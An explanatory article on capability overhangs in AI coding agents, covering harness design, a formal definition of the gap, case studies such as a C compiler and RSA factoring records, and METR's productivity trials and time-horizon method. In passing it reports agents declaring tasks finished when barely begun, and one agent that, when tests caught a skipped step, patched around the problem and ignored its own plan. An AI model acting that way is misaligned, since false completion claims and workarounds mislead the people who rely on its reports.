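# Capability overhang in AI coding agents: how much unused ability existing models have on well-specified tasks, and how to measure it

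## What a capability overhang is and what a coding agent consists of

A capability overhang is the gap between what an existing AI model can do under good conditions and what it does in ordinary use. People now apply the term mainly to coding agents, which are language models that write, run and test software with little human help. If the gap is large, anyone who judges these systems by everyday results underrates them, and the current model can already deliver some of the progress people expect from the next one. The gap also matters for safety, because a developer who tests a model under poor conditions may miss a dangerous ability that somebody else later brings out.

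The gap is easiest to study on well-specified tasks, where the correct result is defined in advance and a program can check it. An example is "Make these three failing tests pass," as opposed to "Improve this codebase."

### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. Separate software, which developers call a harness or sometimes a scaffold, sends the model its instructions, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the results. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, defines the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the text the model sees. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the software developer Lynch (2026) likens the model to a brain and the software to a body. Lynch calls the software alone the "agent", though the word more often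 covers the model and harness together.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user types a request, the harness puts a lot of text in front of it: general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, rules on which files it may change, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. The request and this added text make up the prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and the model generates new tokens in reply. Vendors count and bill both the tokens a model reads and those it generates.

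The reply contains either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user. If it contains a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times for one request, and it stops when the model produces a message with no tool call.

That final message ends the run whether or not the work is correct. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent ordinarily stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information. Lynch recalls that agents in early 2025 often declared a task finished when they had barely begun it. To the user, an agent that stops too early looks the same as one that cannot do the job, and much of the dispute about overhangs comes from the difficulty of distinguishing them.

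Other limits can also end or spoil a run. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, and the prompt grows with each pass through the loop. When the prompt nears the limit, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Users can also cap the number of passes or the money spent and, on some models, set an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

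Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a request to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a single file of code. On the first pass through the loop, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the file and the tests. On the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix and the loop ends. With a cap of two passes, the same model would have stopped before changing anything.

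### The gap as a formula

Write *m* for a model and *T* for a set of tasks. Write *s* for a setup, meaning everything other than the model that affects a run: the harness, the instructions, the specification, the tests and the budget. Let S(*m*, *s*, *T*) be the share of the tasks that the model solves in that setup, averaged over repeated runs, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Let *B* be the most that anyone is prepared to spend, and let *s*₀ be the default setup: the tool as shipped, with an ordinary short request and the usual limits. Then

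overhang = max { S(*m*, *s*, *T*) : *s* costs at most *B* } − S(*m*, *s*₀, *T*)

In words, take the best score that the model reaches in any affordable setup and subtract its score in the default one.

If the default setup fits within the budget, the overhang cannot be negative, because the default is one of the setups over which the maximum is taken. Saying that a model "has an overhang" is therefore almost uninformative unless the size is given. A bigger budget can raise the overhang but never lower it. Since no setup can solve more than all of the tasks, the overhang cannot exceed 1 − S(*m*, *s*₀, *T*).

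The overhang figure also depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model. Suppose the task set contains only the auth.ts request. If the default stops after two passes, it scores 0, a setup with four passes scores 1, and the overhang is 100 percentage points. If the default has no cap, the overhang is zero. If the task is instead the question "what files are here?", which Anthropic expects to take two or three passes, even the capped default may succeed. Better information can also make up for a smaller budget. With a limit of two passes, the user could paste the test failures and both files into the auth.ts request, and the model could then make its edit and rerun the tests on the first pass and report on the second.

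The size of the overhang depends on which harness someone already uses. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five open-source harnesses that all used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The best harness solved 147 tasks (49%), and the other four solved between 102 (34%) and 119 (40%). Measured against the best of the five, the overhang is 15 percentage points for someone who uses the weakest by default and zero for someone who already uses the best.

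At least one harness solved 184 of the tasks, but only 52 were solved by all five. No single harness reached 184, so that total should not be treated as the model's true ability. To reach it, a user would have to know in advance which harness suits which task, or make five attempts and have a reliable way to pick the right one. *ReCreate* calls the extra 37 headroom that a better scaffold could recover, but some of them were probably solved by luck, since five runs of one harness would not solve exactly the same tasks either.

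The share of tasks solved also leaves out speed. Lynch describes asking OpenCode, another coding agent, for a feature of about 1,500 lines. The agent split the work into ten subtasks and did them one after another, although Lynch saw no reason it couldn't do them in parallel. This wasted some of the agent's ability, but the formula counts that waste only if *B* includes a time limit.

### Where the term comes from

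The term "overhang" comes from discussions of computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from a group that studies the future of AI, uses it for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. Many more such systems would then follow the first very soon.

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI presented GPT-3, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones used the word "overhang" in a new sense. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, Jones (2020) wrote that an overhang is when people have long had the ability to build transformative AI but have not done so "because no-one's realised it's possible". Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital.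 Jones argued that such companies could therefore afford a project 100 times larger, and worried that it was only months away. This overhang concerned a system that nobody had yet built, so in the formula above it would be a change of *m*, which the definition rules out.

The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers have also used "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" in several incompatible ways, and advises people to avoid the terms or define them each time.

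By 2023 people were applying the word "overhang" to existing models. In March of that year Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 "has a capability overhang" (reposted in Willison, 2023). He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do when they released it, and so they did not know all the ways it could be misused.

*Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a LessWrong post from the last days of December 2025, first applied the idea to coding agents. It refers to Jones and starts from remarks by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. The post suggests that leading programmers were trying to achieve roughly tenfold gains that depended only on how well they used the tools.

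Readers of the post disagreed. One thought harnesses were far from their ceiling, and pointed out that just telling Claude Code to review its own work improves the output. Another argued that the agent fell far short of a human colleague, citing a case where Claude Code wrote a correct plan for restoring a user's session after a lost connection, then skipped a step when carrying it out. When the tests caught the error, it patched around the problem and ignored the plan. But when prompted to reread the plan, the model found and corrected the mistake. A harness that prompted for this check automatically might have avoided the failure, so the example is at least as consistent with an overhang as with a lack of ability.

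### Three gaps under one name

Writers use "capability overhang" for at least three different things, which an invented example can help distinguish. A team has 100 programming tasks and gives 40 of them to a coding agent, which solves 30. If the team had given it all 100, the agent as shipped would have solved 60. The same model would have solved 75 of them in the best setup the team could afford, with clear specifications and a way for the agent to check its work.

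The 15-task difference between 60 and 75 is the elicitation gap. Elicitation means changing the setup to bring out an ability the model already has. A fair measurement uses the same tasks before and after the change.

The delegation gap is the 30 tasks between 30 and 60, which the agent could do but people do not hand over. Anthropic has looked for this gap in usage data and calls it a "deployment overhang". Changing the harness will not close it if the team never makes the request. If the decision to delegate counts as part of the setup, and a task that nobody hands over counts as unsolved, the two gaps add up to the whole overhang of 45. The split depends on which change comes first. Improving the setup for only the original 40 tasks could add at most ten solved tasks, and the rest of the overhang would then be attributed to delegation.

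Uneven adoption is a difference between people. Suppose a second team with similar work hands more of it to the agent and gets 50 tasks solved. The difference of 20 shows that the first team could do better, but it doesn't show that the limit is 75, which neither team has reached.

OpenAI used several of these meanings within four days in January 2026. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) describes it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. All three rely mostly on evidence of differences between users, such as the finding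 that heavy users of ChatGPT draw on seven times as much of the model's reasoning as typical users. *Ending the Capability Overhang* acknowledges in a footnote that this proxy does not accurately measure the most the tools can do.

OpenAI also has a product to sell. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that executives at OpenAI and Microsoft are giving the same message, that users rather than models are the bottleneck. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* remarks that such a warning is also advertising. This commercial interest does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to ask for measurements.

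Gains from a better model are separate from overhang. If a new model solves 70 of the 100 tasks in the old default setup, the gain of ten over the old model's 60 comes from the model, and the new model has its own overhang of unknown size. Vendors often update the model and the harness together, so a user who notices that the tool has improved cannot tell from that alone which of the two was responsible.

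### Whether anyone could prove the claim wrong

One objection to this definition is that no result could disprove a claimed overhang, so the claim isn't empirical. The definition takes a maximum over all affordable setups, and nobody can try them all. As the pseudonymous writer Gwern puts it, "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". If an agent fails a task in a hundred setups, a believer in the overhang can still reply that another one might work.

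This objection is right about the loose form of the claim, but it no longer applies once somebody names two setups, *s*₀ and *s*₁. With the model and tasks fixed, the difference S(*m*, *s*₁, *T*) − S(*m*, *s*₀, *T*) can be measured. It can be positive, zero or negative, so a prediction about it can fail. If *s*₁ is within the budget, the true difference is also a lower bound on the overhang, because the best setup must do at least as well as *s*₁. A further test is to run a year-old model in today's best harness. Any gain over its original score, at an equal budget, was available all along.

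Upper bounds on the overhang are harder to find, but the default score gives one, because no setup can score above 100%. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a score of about 74% for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that people have checked for quality. For anyone whose default is that harness with the same model, the overhang on those tasks is at most about 26 points.

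*Harness Engineering* also sketches how an agent's success might change as parts are added to its setup, with the model and the tasks held fixed. In this sketch, an agent without a loop and tools achieves nothing. A few simple parts, such as a tool for running commands and a file of notes on the project, raise success quickly, and further additions improve safety and convenience more than the number of tasks solved. The study presents this curve as an intuition and does not measure it. The curve is hard to reconcile with Lynch's complaint that the software remains the bottleneck, though part of that complaint concerns speed, which a score for completed tasks leaves out. If a default agent solves only 5% of a task set, the overhang can be at most 95 percentage points, and researchers can find out how large it actually is only by trying better setups.

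## What practitioners infer from elapsed time and finished tasks

Working programmers who believe that coding agents have a large overhang usually argue that an agent finished in an afternoon a job they think would have taken them weeks. Working programmers seldom make the more complex comparison of running one model on the same tasks in two setups.

### The method and its clocks

A programmer estimates how long a competent person would need for a task, then gives the task to the agent, records how long it runs and checks whether the result works. Dividing the estimate by the agent's time gives a speedup. If the speedup is large and the model has been on sale for months, the programmer concludes that people could have worked this way since its release.

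"The time taken" is ambiguous because people confuse three measurements. The first is how long the agent runs. The second is how long a person spends writing instructions, answering questions, and checking and repairing the result. The third is how long a person would need without the agent, which is nearly always a guess because hardly anyone does the same job both with and without it.

Suppose a programmer estimates a task at eight hours. Writing the instructions takes 20 minutes, the agent runs for two hours, and checking takes 40 minutes. The speedup is fourfold measured by the agent's running time, eightfold by the programmer's one hour of attention, and about 2.7-fold by the three hours from start to finish. If the programmer also watches the agent work, they spend all three hours on the task, and the eightfold speedup drops to about 2.7. Running several agents at once adds another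 ambiguity, since 16 agents working for a day use 16 agent-days but one calendar day.

One commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* claimed that Claude had done what the commenter estimated to be weeks of coding in a few hours. Those hours included only the agent's running time. Before the run, the commenter had also spent a few hours over several days writing design documents with Claude. If the estimate was right, the saving was still large, but the human worked for about as long as the agent did.

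The estimate also depends on which human the programmer compares the agent with. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, times skilled engineers on unfamiliar code to build its scale of task difficulty. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) compares these engineers to new hires in their first days, and points out that someone who knows the code well may finish much faster. The same agent run can therefore seem to save a newcomer much more time than it saves the maintainer.

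Even an accurate speedup doesn't by itself show an overhang. If the tool as shipped completed the eight-hour task from a short request, the elicitation gap on that task is zero, however large the speedup. There may still be a delegation gap, but only if people were doing such tasks by hand. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds at a certain kind of job only one time in twenty will sometimes succeed on the first try, and people are more likely to write about that success than about the failures.

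### What two prominent programmers reported

In late December 2025, Andrej Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He sensed that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined "what has become available over the last ~year", and he thought failing to do so was a matter of skill. He didn't report a specific task or how long it took, so the factor of ten is an impression.

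Ten weeks earlier, in an interview released on 17 October, Karpathy had called the output of agents "slop" and said he mostly preferred autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* guesses that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released about a month before Karpathy's December post, made the difference for many people. If so, much of the tenfold gain came from a better model and was only a few weeks old. Karpathy's own wording suggests that the gain came from tools that had been accumulating for a year. He could have told the two explanations apart by giving one of his December tasks to a model from the summer.

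Boris Cherny replied with a more specific story. Claude Code had a memory leak, meaning it held on to memory it no longer needed. Cherny began looking for the cause by hand, using a tool that records how a program uses memory. A colleague working on the same problem asked Claude to take a snapshot of the program's memory and look for objects that should not be there. Claude found the cause on the first attempt and submitted a fix.

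This is better evidence of an overhang than most anecdotes because two engineers at the same company had the same bug and access to the same agent, and only one thought to ask it. Cherny's explanation was that experienced users remember what older models could not do, so new graduates, who have no such memories, sometimes get more out of the current one. If so, the difference between the two engineers was a delegation gap. However, Cherny did not report how long either approach took or how often a request like the colleague's fails.

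Cherny also reported that in 30 days he had merged 259 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program), almost nine a day, with Claude Code and Opus 4.5 writing every line. They added 40,000 lines, about 150 each, and removed 38,000, so the code grew by only about 2,000 lines. Another Anthropic employee had commented that many such changes may be small bug fixes. The figures show that Cherny had stopped typing code, but not how much of his attention the work took or how much he would have merged without the agent. As the post notes, he also has an incentive to promote a product he created.

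The engineer in the same thread whose agent skipped a step of its own plan was using the same model. That engineer had supplied the plan's central idea, because Claude Code kept proposing a design that would have lost the result of any task still in progress. Another daily user, who wrote perhaps 1% of their code by hand, still had to choose the architecture and stop the agent from taking shortcuts. These two users resemble Cherny in the share of lines an agent writes but differ in how much steering they describe, which a count of merged changes doesn't measure.

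### A C compiler in two weeks

Longer projects with published costs are more informative. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions. They read 2 billion tokens and generated 140 million, which cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line of the finished program. The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

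Carlini used a simple harness that ran Claude Code in an endless loop, starting a new session whenever the last one ended. No agent was in charge of the others. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small file into a shared folder, which kept two agents from doing the same task.

Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he put a lot of work into supporting the agents that wrote it. He set out the overall design, collected test suites, and wrote new tests when he saw the agents making a certain kind of mistake. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block faulty changes.

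Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents tried to compile Linux. Until then, each agent had picked a different failing test. Linux was one enormous test, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a program that compiled a random selection of files with the new compiler and the rest of Linux with GCC, an established compiler. If the result failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in that selection, so different agents could work on different files again. A person who understood the problem had to think of this. Carlini does not say how many hours he spent, so the human effort behind the two weeks of calendar time is unknown.

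Carlini says that $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, but he doesn't estimate how long that would have taken. Comparing its development time with a human's would also require a human-written compiler with the same defects. The new compiler cannot produce compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it calls GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a runnable program, were still faulty. Its output runs less efficiently with all optimisations on than GCC's does with all of them off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but often failed because the fixes broke other features.

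Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's (2026) summary. Lattner thought that agents now automate implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. Carlini's account of his own role supports this view.

Most of the achievement came from a new model, Opus 4.6, which came out the day Carlini published his account. He had set the same project for earlier models in the series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Carlini does not say whether the harness and tests stayed the same between attempts, so changes to them may account for some of the step from there to compiling Linux.

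There was probably an overhang as well, because a single session of Claude Code would have stopped long before finishing a compiler. Carlini reports no run of Opus 4.6 in that default setup, so nobody can say how many of the compiler's features depended on the loop, the tests or the extra agents.

Few users make even Carlini's comparison between old and new models. Willison (2026) had early access to Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but had trouble finding tasks that they could do and their predecessors could not. He thought the compiler was the most convincing example. So when somebody credits a success to the latest release, an older model might have managed it too.

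### Two factoring records in 16 days

The second pair of cases comes from cryptography. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. Factoring them is an ideal well-specified task, because anyone can check an answer with a single division.

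The record for factoring RSA numbers had stood since 2020, when a team factored RSA-250 (829 bits). The computation took roughly 2,700 core-years (one processor core running for 2,700 years), spread over tens of thousands of machines and a few months (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, factored RSA-260 (862 bits). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 (896 bits).

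Neither record needed new mathematics. kjfriedo summarises Lu's technical account in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used the best known method, the general number field sieve, and started from CADO-NFS, the open-source program that the 2020 team had used. Devin agents helped move the heavy parts of the calculation to graphics processors (GPUs), optimise the code, tune its settings and organise the runs. Lu estimates that this made the longest stage about ten times cheaper than it would have been with the best publicly known software.

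That stage, called sieving, searches for numerical relations that a later stage combines into the factors. It took 3,813 of the calculation's roughly 4,900 GPU-days. Lu puts the equivalent cost at about $414,000. The calculation lasted about two weeks, so about 350 GPUs were running on average.

Those two weeks are how long the finished program ran, which none of the three clocks measures. They exclude the time Lu and the agents spent writing and improving the program, which would show what the agents contributed. The cost likewise covers running the program and excludes the cost of using the agents.

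It is hard to tell from a finished result how somebody produced it, as the first reports on Lu's 130-digit answer show. Before Lu published his account, Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly used no AI and that, according to a colleague, the work may have taken at least seven months by hand. Six days after announcing the factors, Lu described what Devin had done.

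*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both factors, so that result is also beyond dispute. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That implies an average of around 1,100 GPUs. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that these were idle machines. The factors are correct, but that does not show that the software is well written or would work on another number.

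Both projects were ports, meaning they adapted a working program to a new language or new hardware. Ports suit agents well because the original program shows what the new one should produce. Lattner's review of the C compiler also identified rewriting and translation as work that is passing to AI. But making a program fast also takes experiments, and a person may have to keep prompting the agent to run them. In *quadratic sieve*, Lawrence describes using Codex to write a program for an older factoring method. Codex wrote reliable code and gave Lawrence a "tremendous productivity boost", but it tended to stop after checking that the code worked, so Lawrence had to keep asking for measurements.

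Whether the records reveal an overhang depends on how old the models were. Devin and Claude are products that have each run on many successive models, and kjfriedo, summarizing Lu's account, does not say which one Devin used. Two records within 16 days, after six years without any, are equally consistent with an ability that went unused until somebody tried and with models that had only just become good enough. Lu's methods may also have helped Weis set the second record, since Lu published them ten days before Weis finished.

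Hardware had certainly been lying unused. The method and the open-source program were years old and the GPUs were already in place, so skilled engineers could have written the GPU version without AI. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, describes the year's results as "faster engineering, not a math break". The case resembles the older meaning of "overhang", which referred to hardware. Agents may have made the GPU version much easier to write, but the tenfold saving in sieving measures the improvement in the software, not the models' unused ability.

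### What happened when METR timed the work

All of these accounts come from people who succeeded, and most rely on someone's estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. METR tested such estimates in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real issues they intended to fix, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

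Issues took the developers 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

On an issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers in the trial took about 119 minutes with it and believed they had taken about 80, so their impression was off by a factor of about 1.5. An error that large can make a slowdown look like a speedup, so a programmer's report of being 20% or 30% faster is nearly worthless as evidence. The same error would reduce a reported tenfold gain only to about sevenfold. But the developers in the trial had just done the work they were judging. Somebody who says that an agent saved them weeks could be wrong by much more, because they are guessing how long it would have taken to do work that nobody did.

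Becker, who works at METR, suggests several unproven reasons for the slowdown. The developers may have been too optimistic about AI and kept using it when it wasn't helping. They often knew the solution already, so explaining it to the AI added work. They also had to check the AI's output.

The same agent can save one developer a lot of time and slow another down, and experts are the hardest to speed up because they can do the task quickly themselves. Let *h* be the time a developer needs to do a task alone, *a* the time they need to instruct the agent, wait for it and check the result, and *p* the chance that the agent succeeds. If a failure means doing the whole task by hand, the expected time with the agent is *a* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which is less than *h* only when *p* is greater than *a*/*h*. For an eight-hour task that takes one hour to delegate, the agent saves time on average if it succeeds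 more than 12.5% of the time. For a maintainer who could fix a bug in 20 minutes and would need 15 to delegate it, the agent must succeed more than 75% of the time.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how AI tools affect developers. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant could believe that AI had slowed them down at the time, but found this much harder to believe of models released only a few months later. The trial is still useful for what it shows about how people judge their own speed, and the participant's remark is itself a judgement of this kind.

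METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

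The second trial ran into trouble because developers had come to rely on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI.

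METR argues that the bias is limited because these problems seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks, but a minority of tasks can account for most of the hours. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and two that take 20 hours each. If AI cuts the time for the short tasks by 10% and the long ones by 90%, the total falls from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

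Success stories have the opposite bias, since people tell them about the tasks that METR's participants held back. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)*, an outside reanalysis, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Its estimates of the speedup range from about 5% to 25%, and the 20% estimate uses assumptions chosen to favour AI. These estimates are far below Karpathy's factor of ten, but the adjustment depends on guesses about work that was not part of the trial.

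Time was also hard to measure. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and they could not easily say how much time the first task had taken. METR's time measurements were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. As one remedy, METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks, with or without AI, so that they can no longer choose which tasks to submit.

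## Measuring ability in human working time

METR's best-known measurement of agents uses a fixed set of tasks to estimate an agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR finds this time by paying people to do the work and timing them. The time horizon doesn't measure how much time AI saves any particular developer.

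A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured in human working time, not how long an agent can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The first step is to collect tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, without changing what it does, takes eight hours. A program scores every task, so all of them are well specified.

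METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. If nobody finished the task, or nobody tried it, a researcher estimates the length.

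Next, METR runs the agent several times on every task (eight times in the original study, six in its current procedure) and records how often it succeeds. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. Write *t* for the human time a task takes and *p*(*t*) for the agent's chance of completing it. Then

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. The difference log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* counts how many times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. The slope *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. (METR writes the curve with natural logarithms, so its slopes are 1.44 times the ones here.)

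Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the agent completes it |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which *p* is 0.8. At that length, *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by *b*, which is 0.6, gives 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for the 50% horizon. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found similar curves for real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

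Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need a success rate well above 80%. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The length of a task is only a rough guide to whether a given agent can do it, even at the length where the agent succeeds half the time overall. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

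### From a horizon to an overhang

A time horizon describes one model in one setup, so it doesn't measure overhang. METR chooses each model's harness by testing on a small set of practice tasks, fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, and limits the tokens and time for each run. METR takes more care than most users do, but its setup may still fall short of the best one.

Measuring an overhang requires two time horizons for the same model on the same tasks, *h*₀ in the default setup and *h*₁ in a better one. The ratio *r* = *h*₁/*h*₀ expresses the gap. METR's comparison of its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex gives such a ratio.

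The same ratio *r* can produce different gaps in pass rates, depending on the length of the tasks. Suppose a better setup doubles the horizon in the example from one hour to two and leaves the slope unchanged. The chance of success then rises from 50% to 65% on one-hour tasks, from 14% to 23% on eight-hour tasks, and from 80% to 88% on 12-minute tasks. The gap is 15 percentage points on the one-hour tasks but only eight on the 12-minute tasks. As long as the curve fits, the ratio does not depend on which tasks are chosen.

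Forecasters like the ratio because they can convert it into time. If the horizon of the best models doubles every *D* months, then

months of progress = *D* × log₂ *r*

If the time horizon of new models doubles every seven months, a setup that doubles an existing model's horizon gives the same gain as waiting seven months for better models. Quadrupling the horizon is equivalent to waiting 14 months, and raising it by half is equivalent to waiting about four.

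The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, *D*. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. Using only models from 2024, they got 143 days, and on SWE-bench Verified about 70 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 3.6 months, taken from The Information's coverage of METR's November 2026 update. Across these estimates, a doubled horizon equals roughly ten weeks to seven months of progress. When progress speeds up, the same overhang equals fewer months, even though nobody has learned to use the model any better.

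METR also picks a harness for each new model. Some of the growth in horizons may therefore come from better harnesses, so *D* is not purely a measure of progress in models.

The conversion also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which seems to be false. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although *r* is 10 in both cases.

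The choice of threshold can matter just as much. Suppose a new setup makes the agent in the example more reliable on short tasks but less reliable on long ones, so that the slope rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and the 50% horizon stays at 60 minutes. The 80% horizon rises from 12 minutes to 27, which is equivalent to eight months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. Whether the setup appears to help therefore depends on which of the two ratios is reported.

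An older conversion used computing power instead of months. In 2023 Tom Davidson and others proposed measuring an improvement made after training, such as a better prompt or a new tool, by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training computation would have to increase to raise the score as much. A tool that raises a model's score as much as quadrupling its training computation would has a gain of four. Calculating this gain requires knowing how scores rise with training computation, whereas the conversion into months needs only horizons and release dates.

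Both conversions require the tasks to stay the same, but some striking comparisons use different tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style 80% horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the two companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Because the tasks differ as well as the setups, the factor of 33 can't be converted into an 18-month overhang at 3.6 months per doubling.

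The work inside these companies is probably harder to specify and check. Even within METR's original suite, Kwa and colleagues found models did worse on "messier" tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI systems. METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

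### The newest horizons and the ceiling of the task suite

The 50% horizon of OpenAI's models grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. In early 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours, more than double the roughly five hours of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier.

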